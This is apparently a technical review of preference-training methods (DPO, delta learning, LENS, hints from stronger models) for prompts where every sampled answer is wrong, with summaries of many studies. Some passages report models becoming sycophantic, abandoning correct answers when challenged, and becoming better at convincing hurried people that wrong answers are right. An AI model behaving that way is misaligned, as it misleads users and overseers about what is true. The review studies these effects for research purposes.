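They began with a quality they could control exactly, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. After supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. When they instead used DPO to train it to prefer three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference brought the number down to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings on each side left it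 at 6.1, close to the original 5.9.

The model had clearly learned a direction from the pairs rather than a level. That is encouraging for a trainer with two bad answers, since both are at a low level. It is also a reason for caution, because 81 headings is too many, and a pair that favours three over two doesn't show where adding more stops being an improvement.

In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. The standard preference data for this model is expensive to make because strong models, some with 70 billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), write the answers and GPT-4o scores them. Geng and colleagues instead used two small models, with Qwen 2.5 3B writing every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B writing every rejected one, and had no judge score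 the answers. Training on these pairs raised the model's average score on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the standard data.

Model size was a decent substitute for a judge, as GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs. In a separate experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3, when trained to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model from the same family, and fell to 63.2 when trained to prefer the smaller model's.

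Geng and colleagues tested how large the gap has to be by building 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen models, and having GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Wider gaps produced better models up to a gap of about 0.55 points, after which the benefit levelled off. Once the chosen answers were as good as those of the model being trained, raising their quality further made little difference. This conflicts with Pan and colleagues' finding that the chosen answer's quality matters most.

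Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse than no preference training. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. Training made both the chosen and rejected answers less likely, which is the displacement that Razin and colleagues studied. Geng and colleagues suspect that this was harmful because both answers were far better than the model's own, so training suppressed good behaviour. If they are right, displacement should do less damage when both answers are bad, as long as the probability moves to something better.

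### Why two poor teachers can help a better student

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple method that sorts items into two classes by a weighted sum of their features. The weights of such a model define a direction in space. If the items are spread evenly in all directions, the model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the perfect one. The argument then runs as follows, with numbers added for illustration:

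1. Take two poor teachers. The cosine of the angle to the perfect direction is 0.3 for the better teacher (60% accuracy) and 0.1 for the worse one (53%). The student is already better than both, with a cosine of 0.6 (70.5%).
2. Training the student to prefer the first teacher's labels to the second's moves it along the difference between their two directions.
3. The part of this difference that lies along the perfect direction is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. It is positive however poor the teachers are, provided the first is better than the second.
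4. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, these are usually almost perpendicular to the student's errors, so they do little harm at first.

If all these errors are perpendicular to one another, adding a tenth of the difference to the student's direction raises its accuracy from 70.5% to 70.8%. Adding three tenths lowers it to 70.1%, because the teachers' errors build up. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only for a suitable length of training.

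The fourth step would be a problem for a pair from a single policy, because the proof requires the errors in the two answers to be mostly unrelated to the student's own errors. When the policy generates both answers, their errors are its own. In the self-consistent mistakes that Tan and colleagues studied, the two answers even contain the same errors.

### Weak answers are often right

Many of the answers used in the Tülu experiments were not bad, so the results do not show that bad answers are good training material. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the standard data. Qwen 2.5 3B solves 78% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. On the harder MATH benchmark, it solves 63%, twice as many as the Tülu model it helped train. It counts as weak only because its average over all eleven benchmarks is almost equal to the Tülu model's.

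Some of the results are harder to dismiss. The Tülu model's GSM8K score rose from 76.0 to 81.5 when the chosen answers came from Llama 3.2 3B, which is slightly worse than the Tülu model on that benchmark. Even when they came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is 11.4 points worse on average, the Tülu model gained 2.1 points. So a model can learn from answers worse than its own, but whether it can learn from two answers that both fail is a separate question.

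The same caution applies to the best-known use of the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an early attempt to improve the preference data by using better models to write the answers. The new data worked no better than the previous generation's, probably because the answers were so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. The developers then tried to widen the gap by combining pairs based on model size with pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and found that the two kinds produced complementary gains.

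Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the mixture contained 125,000 pairs of each kind and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. In the size-based pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, so the 7B version of Olmo 3 was learning from chosen answers by a much larger model. This supports the claim that contrast matters, but it provides little evidence about pairs in which both answers are bad.

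### When most of the answers really are wrong

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, checked size-based labels, which favour the larger model's answer, against known correct answers. They made three sets of pairs from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and four from MuSiQue, a set of questions that a model can answer only by combining several searches. Exactly one answer was right in 17.6% to 23.6% of the pairs. In those pairs, the larger model had written the right answer 84.5% to 89.1% of the time for the search questions, but only about 66% of the time for the mathematics problems. The label therefore favoured the wrong answer in about a third of those mathematics pairs.

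The larger models solve between 74% and 84% of GSM8K problems. If they did about as well on the training problems, both answers were wrong in less than 20% of the mathematics pairs, so what Sun and colleagues say about the remaining pairs, that both answers are usually wrong, cannot be true of the mathematics ones.

On MuSiQue, the larger models score only 22 to 26 out of 100, even with credit for partly correct answers. The label check implies that the smaller model alone was right in about 2% to 3% of the pairs. Together, these figures suggest that both answers were wrong in roughly 70% or more of the search pairs.

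Training on the search pairs still helped. It raised Qwen3-8B's average over seven search benchmarks from 50.7 to between 50.9 and 53.7, depending on the set, even though Qwen3-8B was already better than all the models that wrote the answers. When Sun and colleagues instead trained it to imitate the chosen answers from one of the sets, it got worse. But in about 16% to 19% of the pairs in each set, the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong, and those pairs might account for the whole gain. Training on a further set, with answers from two sizes of a search model called ZeroSearch, lowered the MuSiQue score by 1.3 points, so pairing answers from a larger and a smaller model does not always help.

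Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested each kind of pair separately. They sampled answers to 3,500 mathematics problems from a single model, Nemotron-4B, and used them to train the larger Nemotron-8B. Each of four runs used only one kind of pair: a right answer chosen over a wrong one, two wrong answers, two right answers, or a wrong answer chosen over a right one.

Nemotron-8B started at about 71.1% on mathematics benchmarks. Training on right-over-wrong pairs raised this to 73.0%, the best result, and training on wrong-over-wrong pairs raised it to 71.9%, the worst. On science and engineering questions, which were not in the training data, the two models were nearly level at 57.3% and 57.1%, slightly above those trained on pairs whose rejected answer was right. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns is about the quality of the reasoning,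 not the final answer.

Even pairs that favoured a wrong answer over a right one improved the mathematics score, so part of the gain probably comes from something other than the labels, such as a general effect of DPO training on worked solutions. The 0.8-point gain from wrong-over-wrong pairs is therefore weak evidence that the less wrong answers taught the model anything.

These problems were within the model's ability. The same 3,500 problems supplied every kind of pair, including pairs of right answers and pairs of wrong ones, so Nemotron-4B must have succeeded at least twice and failed at least twice in its eight attempts at each problem. A wrong answer to such a problem may contain most of a working method. Wrong answers to a problem with a pass rate near zero may contain much less that is useful.

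### The model learns the other differences too

Two models of different sizes differ in more than quality. One might write longer answers or use more headings, and DPO cannot tell these habits apart from better reasoning. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how far such a habit gives the label away. Suppose the model that writes all the chosen answers shows some habit with probability p_c, and the model that writes all the rejected answers shows it with probability p_r. Someone who guesses the chosen answer from that habit alone will be right with probability

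½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

If the larger model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a guess based on headings is right 75% of the time. More data from the same two models does not help, because headings remain more common in the larger model's answers. With many models, the one that uses headings more often sometimes wrote the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one, so much of the effect can cancel out.

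Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the chosen answers to GSM8K problems from formatting alone, excluding length. It separated chosen from rejected answers perfectly for one pair of models, and for another it ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one 83% of the time.

They also got much worse results from training than Geng and colleagues did. Training on judged answers from many models improved OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model, by 4.8 points on average. When a single pair of models wrote all the answers, the average change over several such pairs was −0.1. Drawing on nine models without a judge recovered part of the difference for three of the four models they tried. The two groups used different models and different versions of DPO, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Curci and colleagues also did not remove the formatting differences and retrain,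 which would have shown whether formatting was the cause.

Blank and colleagues studied how the Olmo 3 data affected models' tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged. They took 1,000 factual questions that the models had answered correctly, objected to the answers, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. The 7B model switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. With only the size-based pairs, it switched 35% of the time. When they reversed the labels on those pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%.

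Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the trained model picked up this difference. The researchers found no example of a model giving in to an objection in the training data, so inspecting the pairs one by one would not have revealed the problem.

The concern with both-bad pairs is that correctness no longer separates the answers. When only the chosen answer is right, the pair contains at least one difference that is certainly worth learning. If both are wrong, the useful difference may be small, but the answers can still differ just as much in length, formatting or manner.

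### Two answers from one policy have no natural order

Delta learning labels its pairs by relying on one model being known to be better than the other. Two samples from the same policy have no such difference, so their label must come entirely from a judge. In the logistic regression example, both teachers would have the same cosine, and the useful part of the difference would be zero. One advantage of using a single policy is that both samples share its habits. In Curci and colleagues' formula, p_c and p_r are equal before anyone labels the answers, so no habit predicts the label.

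The DPO update gives an estimate of how much labelling errors matter. Swapping the label reverses the step, and at the start of training all pairs have the same weight. If the judge picks the less wrong answer with probability a, regardless of the pair, the average step is 2a − 1 times what perfect labels would give. That is 11% for the 55.3% average accuracy in Yao and colleagues' tests, and 42% for their best method. If accuracy is below 50%, the average step favours the more wrong answer.

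A judge's accuracy can fall below 50% when it assesses its own work. GPT-4o's accuracy was about a fifth lower on its own wrong answers than on those of the other two models. It was right only 40% of the time on its own wrong answers to Knowledge Crosswords, even with the filter for wide gaps. Yao and colleagues also found that models tend to be better judges on tasks they are good at. A policy that labels its own answers to prompts beyond its ability has both disadvantages.

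A stronger judge would help, and most of the gains that Yao and colleagues report for Llama 3 8B relied on GPT-4o's labels. But a trainer with access to a stronger model could also ask it for a good answer. The trainer could instead have a model judge the reasoning rather than the result. Lee and colleagues had a model rate worked solutions on several qualities, including whether each step followed from the last. They paired solutions from a large model with solutions from a small one, and the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps in that quality trained Nemotron-8B about as well as the full set of 16,500. The same ratings could order two wrong answers from one policy, though Lee and colleagues did not test that.

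Random mistakes by the judge mostly slow training down, since they cancel out over many pairs. Consistent mistakes don't cancel out, and the main worry on hard prompts is that judges will consistently favour whichever wrong answer is more convincing. A person who cannot count the domino coverings, for example, may go by confident prose or a tidy layout. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training on human feedback had made language models better at persuading people with limited time that the models' answers were right, but no better at the tasks.

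Language models have similar weaknesses when they act as judges. Curci and colleagues cite findings that length, formatting and resemblance to the model's own writing influence its verdicts. In Yao and colleagues' tests, though, the longer of two wrong answers was the better one slightly less than half the time.

Mixed pairs offer some protection against this, because a judge who can spot the right answer has good reason to ignore the presentation. When both answers are wrong, even a competent judge has to decide which mistake is worse. Allowing ties and dropping close calls, as Yao and colleagues did, would be safer than forcing a verdict on every pair.

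### Penalising the more confident mistake

A trainer who has a verifier can use wrong answers for training without judging which is better. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) propose a method called LENS for the groups of all-wrong answers that GRPO does not use. In their own training runs with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 16 attempts per problem, nearly 45% of groups contained no right answer early in training, and about 35% contained none at the end.

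LENS starts by treating the policy's probability for an answer as a claim about how likely that answer is to be correct. A confident wrong answer is then a worse mistake than a hesitant one. Write π for the policy's probability of an answer and D for a number that depends on the prompt, which is 1 if there is a single right answer and smaller if there are several. The estimated probability that the answer is correct is π/D. Fitting these estimates to the verifier's marks by maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method, gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a penalty of

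π / (D − π).

The penalty grows with the policy's confidence. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so Feng and colleagues use an average probability per word piece. If every answer in the group is wrong, they set D to twice the highest of these averages. They also divide the penalties by the size of the group.

Suppose a group has two wrong answers, with averages of 0.8 and 0.6. Then D is 1.6, and the penalties are 0.8/0.8 = 1 and 0.6/1.0 = 0.6. Dividing by two gives rewards of −0.5 and −0.3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, −0.4, from each reward, which gives advantages of −0.1 for the more confident answer and +0.1 for the other. Feng and colleagues then reduce the weight of all-wrong groups to a quarter, because the verifier's labels don't show that one answer is better than the other.

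LENS therefore makes the less confident wrong answer more likely, in effect creating a preference pair in which that answer is chosen. In the earlier example with three possible answers, a small step (d = 0.1) that prefers B (40%) to A (58%) raises the correct answer's probability from 2% to 2.03%, while preferring A to B lowers it to 1.96%. LENS would always push A down, whereas a judge might prefer either. With long answers, the match is only approximate, because the average per word piece can rank two answers differently from their full probabilities.

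Yao and colleagues tried labelling pairs by the opposite rule, treating the wrong answer that a model gave more often as the less wrong one. These labels were correct about 56% of the time. The two findings are compatible, because a model's most frequent wrong answer may be slightly closer to the truth than its other mistakes and still be the most important one to make less likely.

On the MATH benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 56.6% accuracy when trained with LENS, compared with 54.1% with ordinary GRPO. The share of problems with at least one right answer in 16 attempts rose from 72.7% to 75.3%. Qwen-2.5-3B improved by 1.5 and 1.8 points on the same two measures. LENS also changes the rewards in groups that contain a right answer, but Feng and colleagues report strong improvements from the all-wrong groups alone.

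LENS requires the trainer to know that every answer in the group is wrong. Ordinary preference labels don't show this, and a trainer who applied the same rule to unchecked pairs would often penalize a good answer because the policy was confident in it. Judges could identify some of the pairs where the rule is safe if they were given a "neither" option. Otherwise, trainers without a verifier have to rely on a judge to find a real difference between two bad answers.

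## Bringing in an answer from a stronger model or a person

On the domino problem, a judge can rank 243 above 89 and a verifier can mark both as wrong, but neither shows the policy how to get 571. A person who knows the method can write it out. Boards three squares wide and 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 squares long have 1, 3, 11, 41, 153 and 571 coverings respectively, and from the third onwards, each number is four times the previous one minus the one before that. If the policy never samples a solution like this, the trainer can use a good answer from a person or a stronger model as the chosen one.

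Training on a correct outside answer can help a lot. In the three-answer example, a training step on the two wrong answers made the correct one less likely, while a step that preferred the correct answer to the more common wrong one quadrupled the correct answer's probability. But an outside answer also reflects wording, habits and background knowledge that differ from the policy's, and these differences cause most of the difficulties with this approach.

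### What happens to an answer that is not in the data

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) make a formal case for outside answers in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. According to their coverage theorem, a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a good answer that appears in none of the preference pairs. If so, pairs of wrong answers could never make the right answer more likely, however many the trainer collected.

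The three-answer example contradicts this, since the correct answer was not in the pair "A over B" and still became less likely. The proof assumes that training can adjust log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] separately for each answer, so it leaves out the rescaling that brings the probabilities back to a total of 100%. That rescaling shrank the correct answer's share. Taking smaller steps does not fix this. If a and b are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, a small step of size d changes the total before rescaling by about (a − b)d, which is proportional to the step.

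A weaker version of the theorem holds. The DPO loss contains no term for an absent answer, so that answer's probability changes only as a side effect of training on other answers. In a real network, where all answers share the same weights, these side effects can help. Yao and colleagues' model solved twice as many shortest-path problems after training only on wrong answers. An outside answer is therefore not strictly necessary, but it allows direct training on the right answer.

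### The policy that DPO converges to

Pan and colleagues also work out which policy DPO would reach with unlimited data. Write π_w(y) for how often y occurs among the chosen answers to a prompt, and π_l(y) for how often it occurs among the rejected ones. If the two answers in a pair are independent draws from these distributions, DPO converges to

π_DPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π_w(y) / π_l(y)]^(1/β),

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

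The formula follows from comparing two sets of odds. Among the pairs that contain both A and B, the odds that A is the chosen answer are π_w(A)π_l(B) to π_w(B)π_l(A). The Bradley–Terry model predicts odds of exp(s(A) − s(B)) to 1, where s is DPO's implied score. The loss is lowest when the two sets of odds match, which requires s(y) to equal log[π_w(y)/π_l(y)] plus a constant. Since s(y) is defined as β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], solving for π(y) gives the formula.

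Suppose a stronger model answers the three-answer prompt correctly 60% of the time, and gives wrong answer A 25% of the time and B 15%. The trainer always marks the stronger model's answer as chosen and an answer from the untrained policy as rejected, so π_l equals π_ref. With β = 1, π_l and π_ref cancel, and the trained policy ends up with the stronger model's probabilities. With the more usual β = 0.1, the formula divides the stronger model's probability for each answer by the untrained policy's and raises that ratio to the tenth power. The ratio is 0.60/0.02 = 30 for the correct answer and below 1 for the other two, so practically all the probability goes to the correct answer.

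Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve. The example suggests a looser limit, since with β = 0.1 the policy becomes more reliable than the model that wrote the chosen answers. The correct answer needs to be more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If it appears in neither, the ratio is 0/0 and the formula does not determine the correct answer's probability.

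Real preference data is far from this ideal. A typical dataset has only a few answers to each prompt, so most possible answers occur once or not at all. The formula therefore predicts the direction of training better than its end point.

### How much the quality of the chosen answer matters

To test this in practice, Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model Geng and colleagues used. They collected five answers to each prompt and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. In one series of runs, they always rejected the worst answer and varied the chosen one. In another, they always chose the best answer and varied the rejected one. The table shows some results for UltraFeedback prompts. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language-model judge prefers the trained model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. TruthfulQA tests whether a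 model repeats common misconceptions.

| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |

Improving the chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. Replacing the worst rejected answer with one almost as good as the chosen answer lowered the score by only 2.9 points. Improving the chosen answers also widened the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so Pan and colleagues ran further experiments to separate the two effects. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers stayed the same.

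Geng and colleagues found, by contrast, that improving the chosen answers made little difference once they were as good as the model's own. The choice of benchmark may explain part of the disagreement. The largest effect in Pan and colleagues' table is on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to general requests. On GSM8K, where each answer is right or wrong, the five trained models are within 1.8 points of one another. The labels "low" and "worst" are also relative to the other answers to the same prompt, so even the low answers may have been acceptable. Pan and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that improving the chosen answers makes a better general assistant, but they do not test prompts that the model cannot answer.

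### Always choosing the stronger model's answer

The most obvious way to use a stronger model is to make its answer the chosen one and the policy's failed answer the rejected one. Pan and colleagues prove that if the rejected answers always come from the current policy and β is small, DPO becomes almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. DPO pushes each rejected answer down in proportion to how often the policy gives it, and because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1, these pushes cancel out on average.

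Their experimental results are consistent with the proof. On the UltraFeedback prompts, DPO with fixed chosen answers and fresh rejected ones scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and 79.7 on GSM8K, compared with 35.8 and 79.5 for supervised fine-tuning. Training on such pairs mostly teaches the policy to imitate the stronger model.

A similar set-up did badly in *AIR*, where half of the answers came from the Tülu model and half from other models. Preferring the higher-scoring answer, regardless of its source, gave an average of 29.39 on three benchmarks. Always preferring the outside answer gave only 15.88, slightly below the model's 16.87 before any preference training. Always preferring the model's own answer gave 23.37. *AIR* explains these results by saying that the model learned superficial signs of where an answer came from, and that always rejecting its own answers suppressed its normal way of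 writing.

Both experiments started from the same Tülu model, but only one worked. One possible reason is that Pan and colleagues kept generating new rejected answers as the policy changed, whereas *AIR* used samples from the untrained model throughout.

The convergence formula shows why this could matter. Suppose the stronger model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the policy in 30%, and headings make no difference to quality. With fixed rejected answers and β = 0.1, the formula raises the ratios to the tenth power, and the trained policy uses headings in practically every answer. If the rejected answers come from the current policy instead, headings become more common among them as the policy catches up. With the current policy in place of π_l, the formula gives a final rate of about 77%. Training on fresh samples therefore limits how far the policy overshoots, which is an advantage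 of short rounds in iterative training.

### Mixing the two sources

Letting outside answers sometimes lose can also stop the policy from learning to recognise the source. The best mixture in *AIR* paired one of the policy's answers with each of four outside answers and chose the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This did 1.38 points better on average than pairs of only outside answers, and 2.56 points better than pairs of only the policy's own answers.

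Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, also found that an equal mixture worked best. On AlpacaEval, the Tülu model scored 20.6 when trained on the mixture, 15.2 on its own answers and 14.2 on outside answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 29.4, 27.3 and 27.9, respectively. Sampling the policy's answers with more randomness also makes them more varied, but it made them worse and did not produce the same gain. The best of these runs scored 26.9.

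Which pairs worked better depended on the task. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pairs of the model's own answers beat outside pairs by 5.7 points on mathematics prompts and 7.0 on coding prompts, but outside pairs did better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi suggest relying on the model's own answers where answers are easy to check, and on outside data where a prompt has many good answers.

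This seems to count against outside answers on the tasks where both-bad pairs are easiest to identify. But the outside answers came from models ranging from GPT-4 down to much weaker ones with 7 billion parameters, and the prompts were not ones the policy had failed. If the policy can sometimes solve a problem, its own correct solution may well be the best one to learn from, but we can't tell from this comparison what to do when it has none. Li and Khashabi also found that filtering the outside data for quality improved the mixture further.

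Hard prompts also complicate mixing. If the policy always fails on them and the stronger model always succeeds, the stronger model's answer wins every time, even if the scoring is fair. The trainer could balance this by including easier prompts on which the policy's answer sometimes wins, so that an answer's source no longer predicts its label across the whole dataset.

### Distribution shift

Even when labels don't depend on an answer's source, a policy can have trouble learning from text it would rarely write. The policy chooses each token based on all the text before it. If a stronger model's solution takes an unfamiliar step early on, the rest of the update trains the policy to continue from text it would almost never have written.

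Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, measure this mismatch with a *consistency weight*,

w = exp( average over t of log[ π(y_t) / Σ_v π(v)² ] ),

where y_t is the word piece at position t and the sum runs over every piece that could have come next. The sum is the probability that the policy would give, on average, to a piece it had sampled itself. A weight near 1 therefore means that the answer looks like the policy's own. On-policy answers usually score above 0.9 and outside answers below 0.6.

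One experiment compared training several models on pairs of answers written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with training them on pairs of their own answers. The outside pairs were clearly better for Mistral-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but little further training. They were worse for two models that were already well-trained assistants. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 46.9 with the outside pairs against 48.1 with its own, and Gemma 2 9B scored 65.8 against 68.4.

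These losses are small, but pairs written by Athene-70B caused a much larger one, so a strong model is not automatically a good source of training data for another model. Gemma 2 9B scored only 57.2 after training on those pairs, although that was still above the 47.9 it scored before preference training.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the mismatch did less harm to Mistral-Base because it had been through less training. The other experiments give this only mixed support. The Tülu model had not been through preference training either, and in *AIR* it did 1.18 points better with all-outside pairs than with its own. But Li and Khashabi found Tülu's own pairs slightly better, and outside pairs slightly better for the more fully trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None of these studies selected prompts that the policy always fails, where its own pairs would be weakest, so the results may well understate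 the value of outside answers on hard prompts.

One remedy is to have the policy rewrite the stronger model's answer in its own words. For Gemma 2 9B, this raised the consistency weight from 0.54 to 0.68 without lowering the reward model's score. With ordinary DPO, training on the rewritten answers gave the same AlpacaEval score as training on the policy's own answers, 68.4. The score with rewritten answers rose to 75.7 under a version of DPO that gives less weight to pairs the policy would be unlikely to write. Wang and colleagues warn that a rewriting prompt that works for one model can fail with another.

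### Human solutions and human edits

Where a dataset contains worked solutions, the trainer can add one to the policy's own samples. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-70B-Chat in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. For each GSM8K problem, they sampled 30 answers and sorted them into right and wrong. They added the human-written solution to the right answers so that this group would never be empty. They then made ten pairs by taking the next answer from each group in turn, returning to the top of a group when it ran out.

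This procedure automatically relies more on the human solution when the policy does badly. If all 30 samples are wrong, the human solution is the chosen answer in all ten pairs. If four are right, it is one of five correct answers and is the chosen answer in two pairs. A stricter version could add the human solution only when every sample is wrong.

Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 81.6% over four rounds, but the human solutions probably contributed little to the gain. Even on a problem with a pass rate of 0.1, all 30 samples fail only 4% of the time, so the model itself produced right answers to most problems. Supervised fine-tuning on the human solutions alone reached only 63.5%, while fine-tuning on the chosen answers from the first round, mostly the model's own, reached 65.2%.

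Pang and colleagues also added a term to the DPO loss,

loss = DPO loss − α · log π(chosen) / length,

which pushes up the probability of the chosen answer itself. Without it, the chosen answers became less likely during training, and accuracy after the first round was 61.8%, compared with 73.1%. A trainer who has paid for a good outside answer has every reason to prevent this kind of displacement. Pang and colleagues say, however, that it is unclear whether the term is necessary when other models write the answers.

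People can also repair an answer instead of writing a new one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes an editing step after annotators have ranked two answers. They could improve the preferred answer themselves or give the model feedback and have it try again. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

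An edited answer keeps most of the policy's wording, so it should cause less distribution shift and give fewer clues about its source. For the domino problem, an annotator could keep the setup of the answer that gives 243 and correct only the counting. But the edited and original answers may be very similar, which increases the risk of the displacement that Razin and colleagues studied. Pairing the edited answer with a quite different wrong answer might be safer, though the Llama 3 report does not test this.

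*Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Chinese AI company Baichuan handled prompts that received only bad answers. Its three best models produced five answers to each prompt. Annotators ranked these and also gave each one absolute scores for helpfulness, fluency and safety. If every answer scored low, people rewrote the answers. This rule required absolute scores because a ranking doesn't show whether even the best answer is bad. Baichuan also trained its reward model to match the absolute scores, which adds information about how good each answer is that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves out.

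Bringing in a human answer works only if people can write a better one. Lin and colleagues say it is unrealistic and uneconomical to expect annotators to write better answers consistently on tasks that need expertise or creativity. Before annotation, they removed prompts beyond the models' abilities, so the rule probably applied more to difficult prompts than to impossible ones. In mathematics, where published solutions often skip steps, they had a language model expand each reference solution in detail. Because the references sometimes contain errors, they told the model to treat them as 95% likely to be correct.

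### A start for the policy to finish

A trainer can also take only part of an outside answer and let the policy write the rest. Wang and colleagues tried this with openings of 2, 4 or 8 tokens from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The policy completed five answers from such openings, and the reward model picked the best and worst, so both answers in a pair began with the stronger model's words.

For Gemma 2 9B, the consistency weight fell only from 0.91 to 0.90, while the average reward rose three quarters of the way to the stronger model's. The AlpacaEval score rose to 71.9, higher than with either the outside pairs or the policy's own. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 50.6, also the best of the three. A few word pieces are unlikely to contain a mathematical method that the policy lacks, so the technique may work mainly by steering the policy towards a better kind of answer that it can already write.

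Harder problems need more help. Much of the recent work on this uses reinforcement learning with a verifier, which produces no update when every answer in a group is wrong. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in one large mathematics set, even with 32 attempts at each. They put the opening of a human solution into the prompt and told the model to build on it. They alternated between problems with and without this help during training, and never trained the model to imitate the human text.

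On a set of hard training problems, the model trained with partial solutions as hints solved 10% more than one trained with standard reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per problem. On competition mathematics, it solved up to 58% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 48% for the untrained model. Qu and colleagues found that imitating full solutions before reinforcement learning often limited later gains, and that mixing outside solutions into reinforcement learning made training unstable. They attribute the success of partial solutions to the model's ability to follow instructions and revisit earlier steps, which helps it apply what it learned with the hint to the original problem.

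Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, adjust how much help the model gets on each problem. They cut a reference solution into equal segments and start by showing the model none of them. They reveal one more segment after a round in which every attempt fails, and hide one after a round with at least one success. They keep a guided answer only if it scores higher than all the unguided attempts, then train the policy to give that answer to the original prompt, without the hint. The same answers could form a DPO pair, with the guided success as the chosen answer and an unguided failure as the rejected one.

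The saving in samples can be large. Let p be the pass rate without help and s the pass rate with it. With K unguided and K_g guided attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K (1 − s)^(K_g).

With an unguided pass rate of p = 0.02 and a guided pass rate of s = 0.3, eight attempts of each kind have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 28% for sixteen unguided attempts. Guidance raises this chance whenever s is greater than p. With eight attempts, hints tend to be used less once the unguided pass rate exceeds 8.3%, because at least one unguided success is then more likely than not.

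Other versions differ mainly in what the policy sees:

- *ADHint* (2025) uses the opening of a stronger model's solution and sets its length by how hard the problem is for the policy.
- *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, describes adding the first part of a worked line of reasoning to hard prompts and shortening it as training goes on.
- *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) has the policy continue from the openings of correct outside solutions, and finds that a fairly small collection is enough to make problems with very low pass rates trainable.
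- *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write a hint after every attempt has failed. That model sees the reference solution and one of the failed attempts, so the hint can address the policy's actual mistake.

Hints can give too much away. If a domino hint contained the answer, 571, the policy could write any plausible argument that ended with 571 and the verifier would pass it. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* therefore rejects hints that reveal the final answer or key intermediate results. The stronger model may also fail to solve the problem. In *Beacon* (2026), which trains models to use tools to reason about images, a solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro can become the basis for a hint only if it is correct.

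### Answers that rest on knowledge the policy lacks

A good answer may depend on knowledge that the policy does not have. Suppose the policy gives two wrong birthplaces for an obscure chemist and a stronger model supplies the right one. Training on that answer might teach the policy the fact, but it might also teach it to name a town confidently whenever someone asks where an obscure person was born. Training on the domino recurrence carries a similar risk. The policy could learn to multiply by four and subtract without learning why this works, and then wrongly apply it to a board five squares wide.

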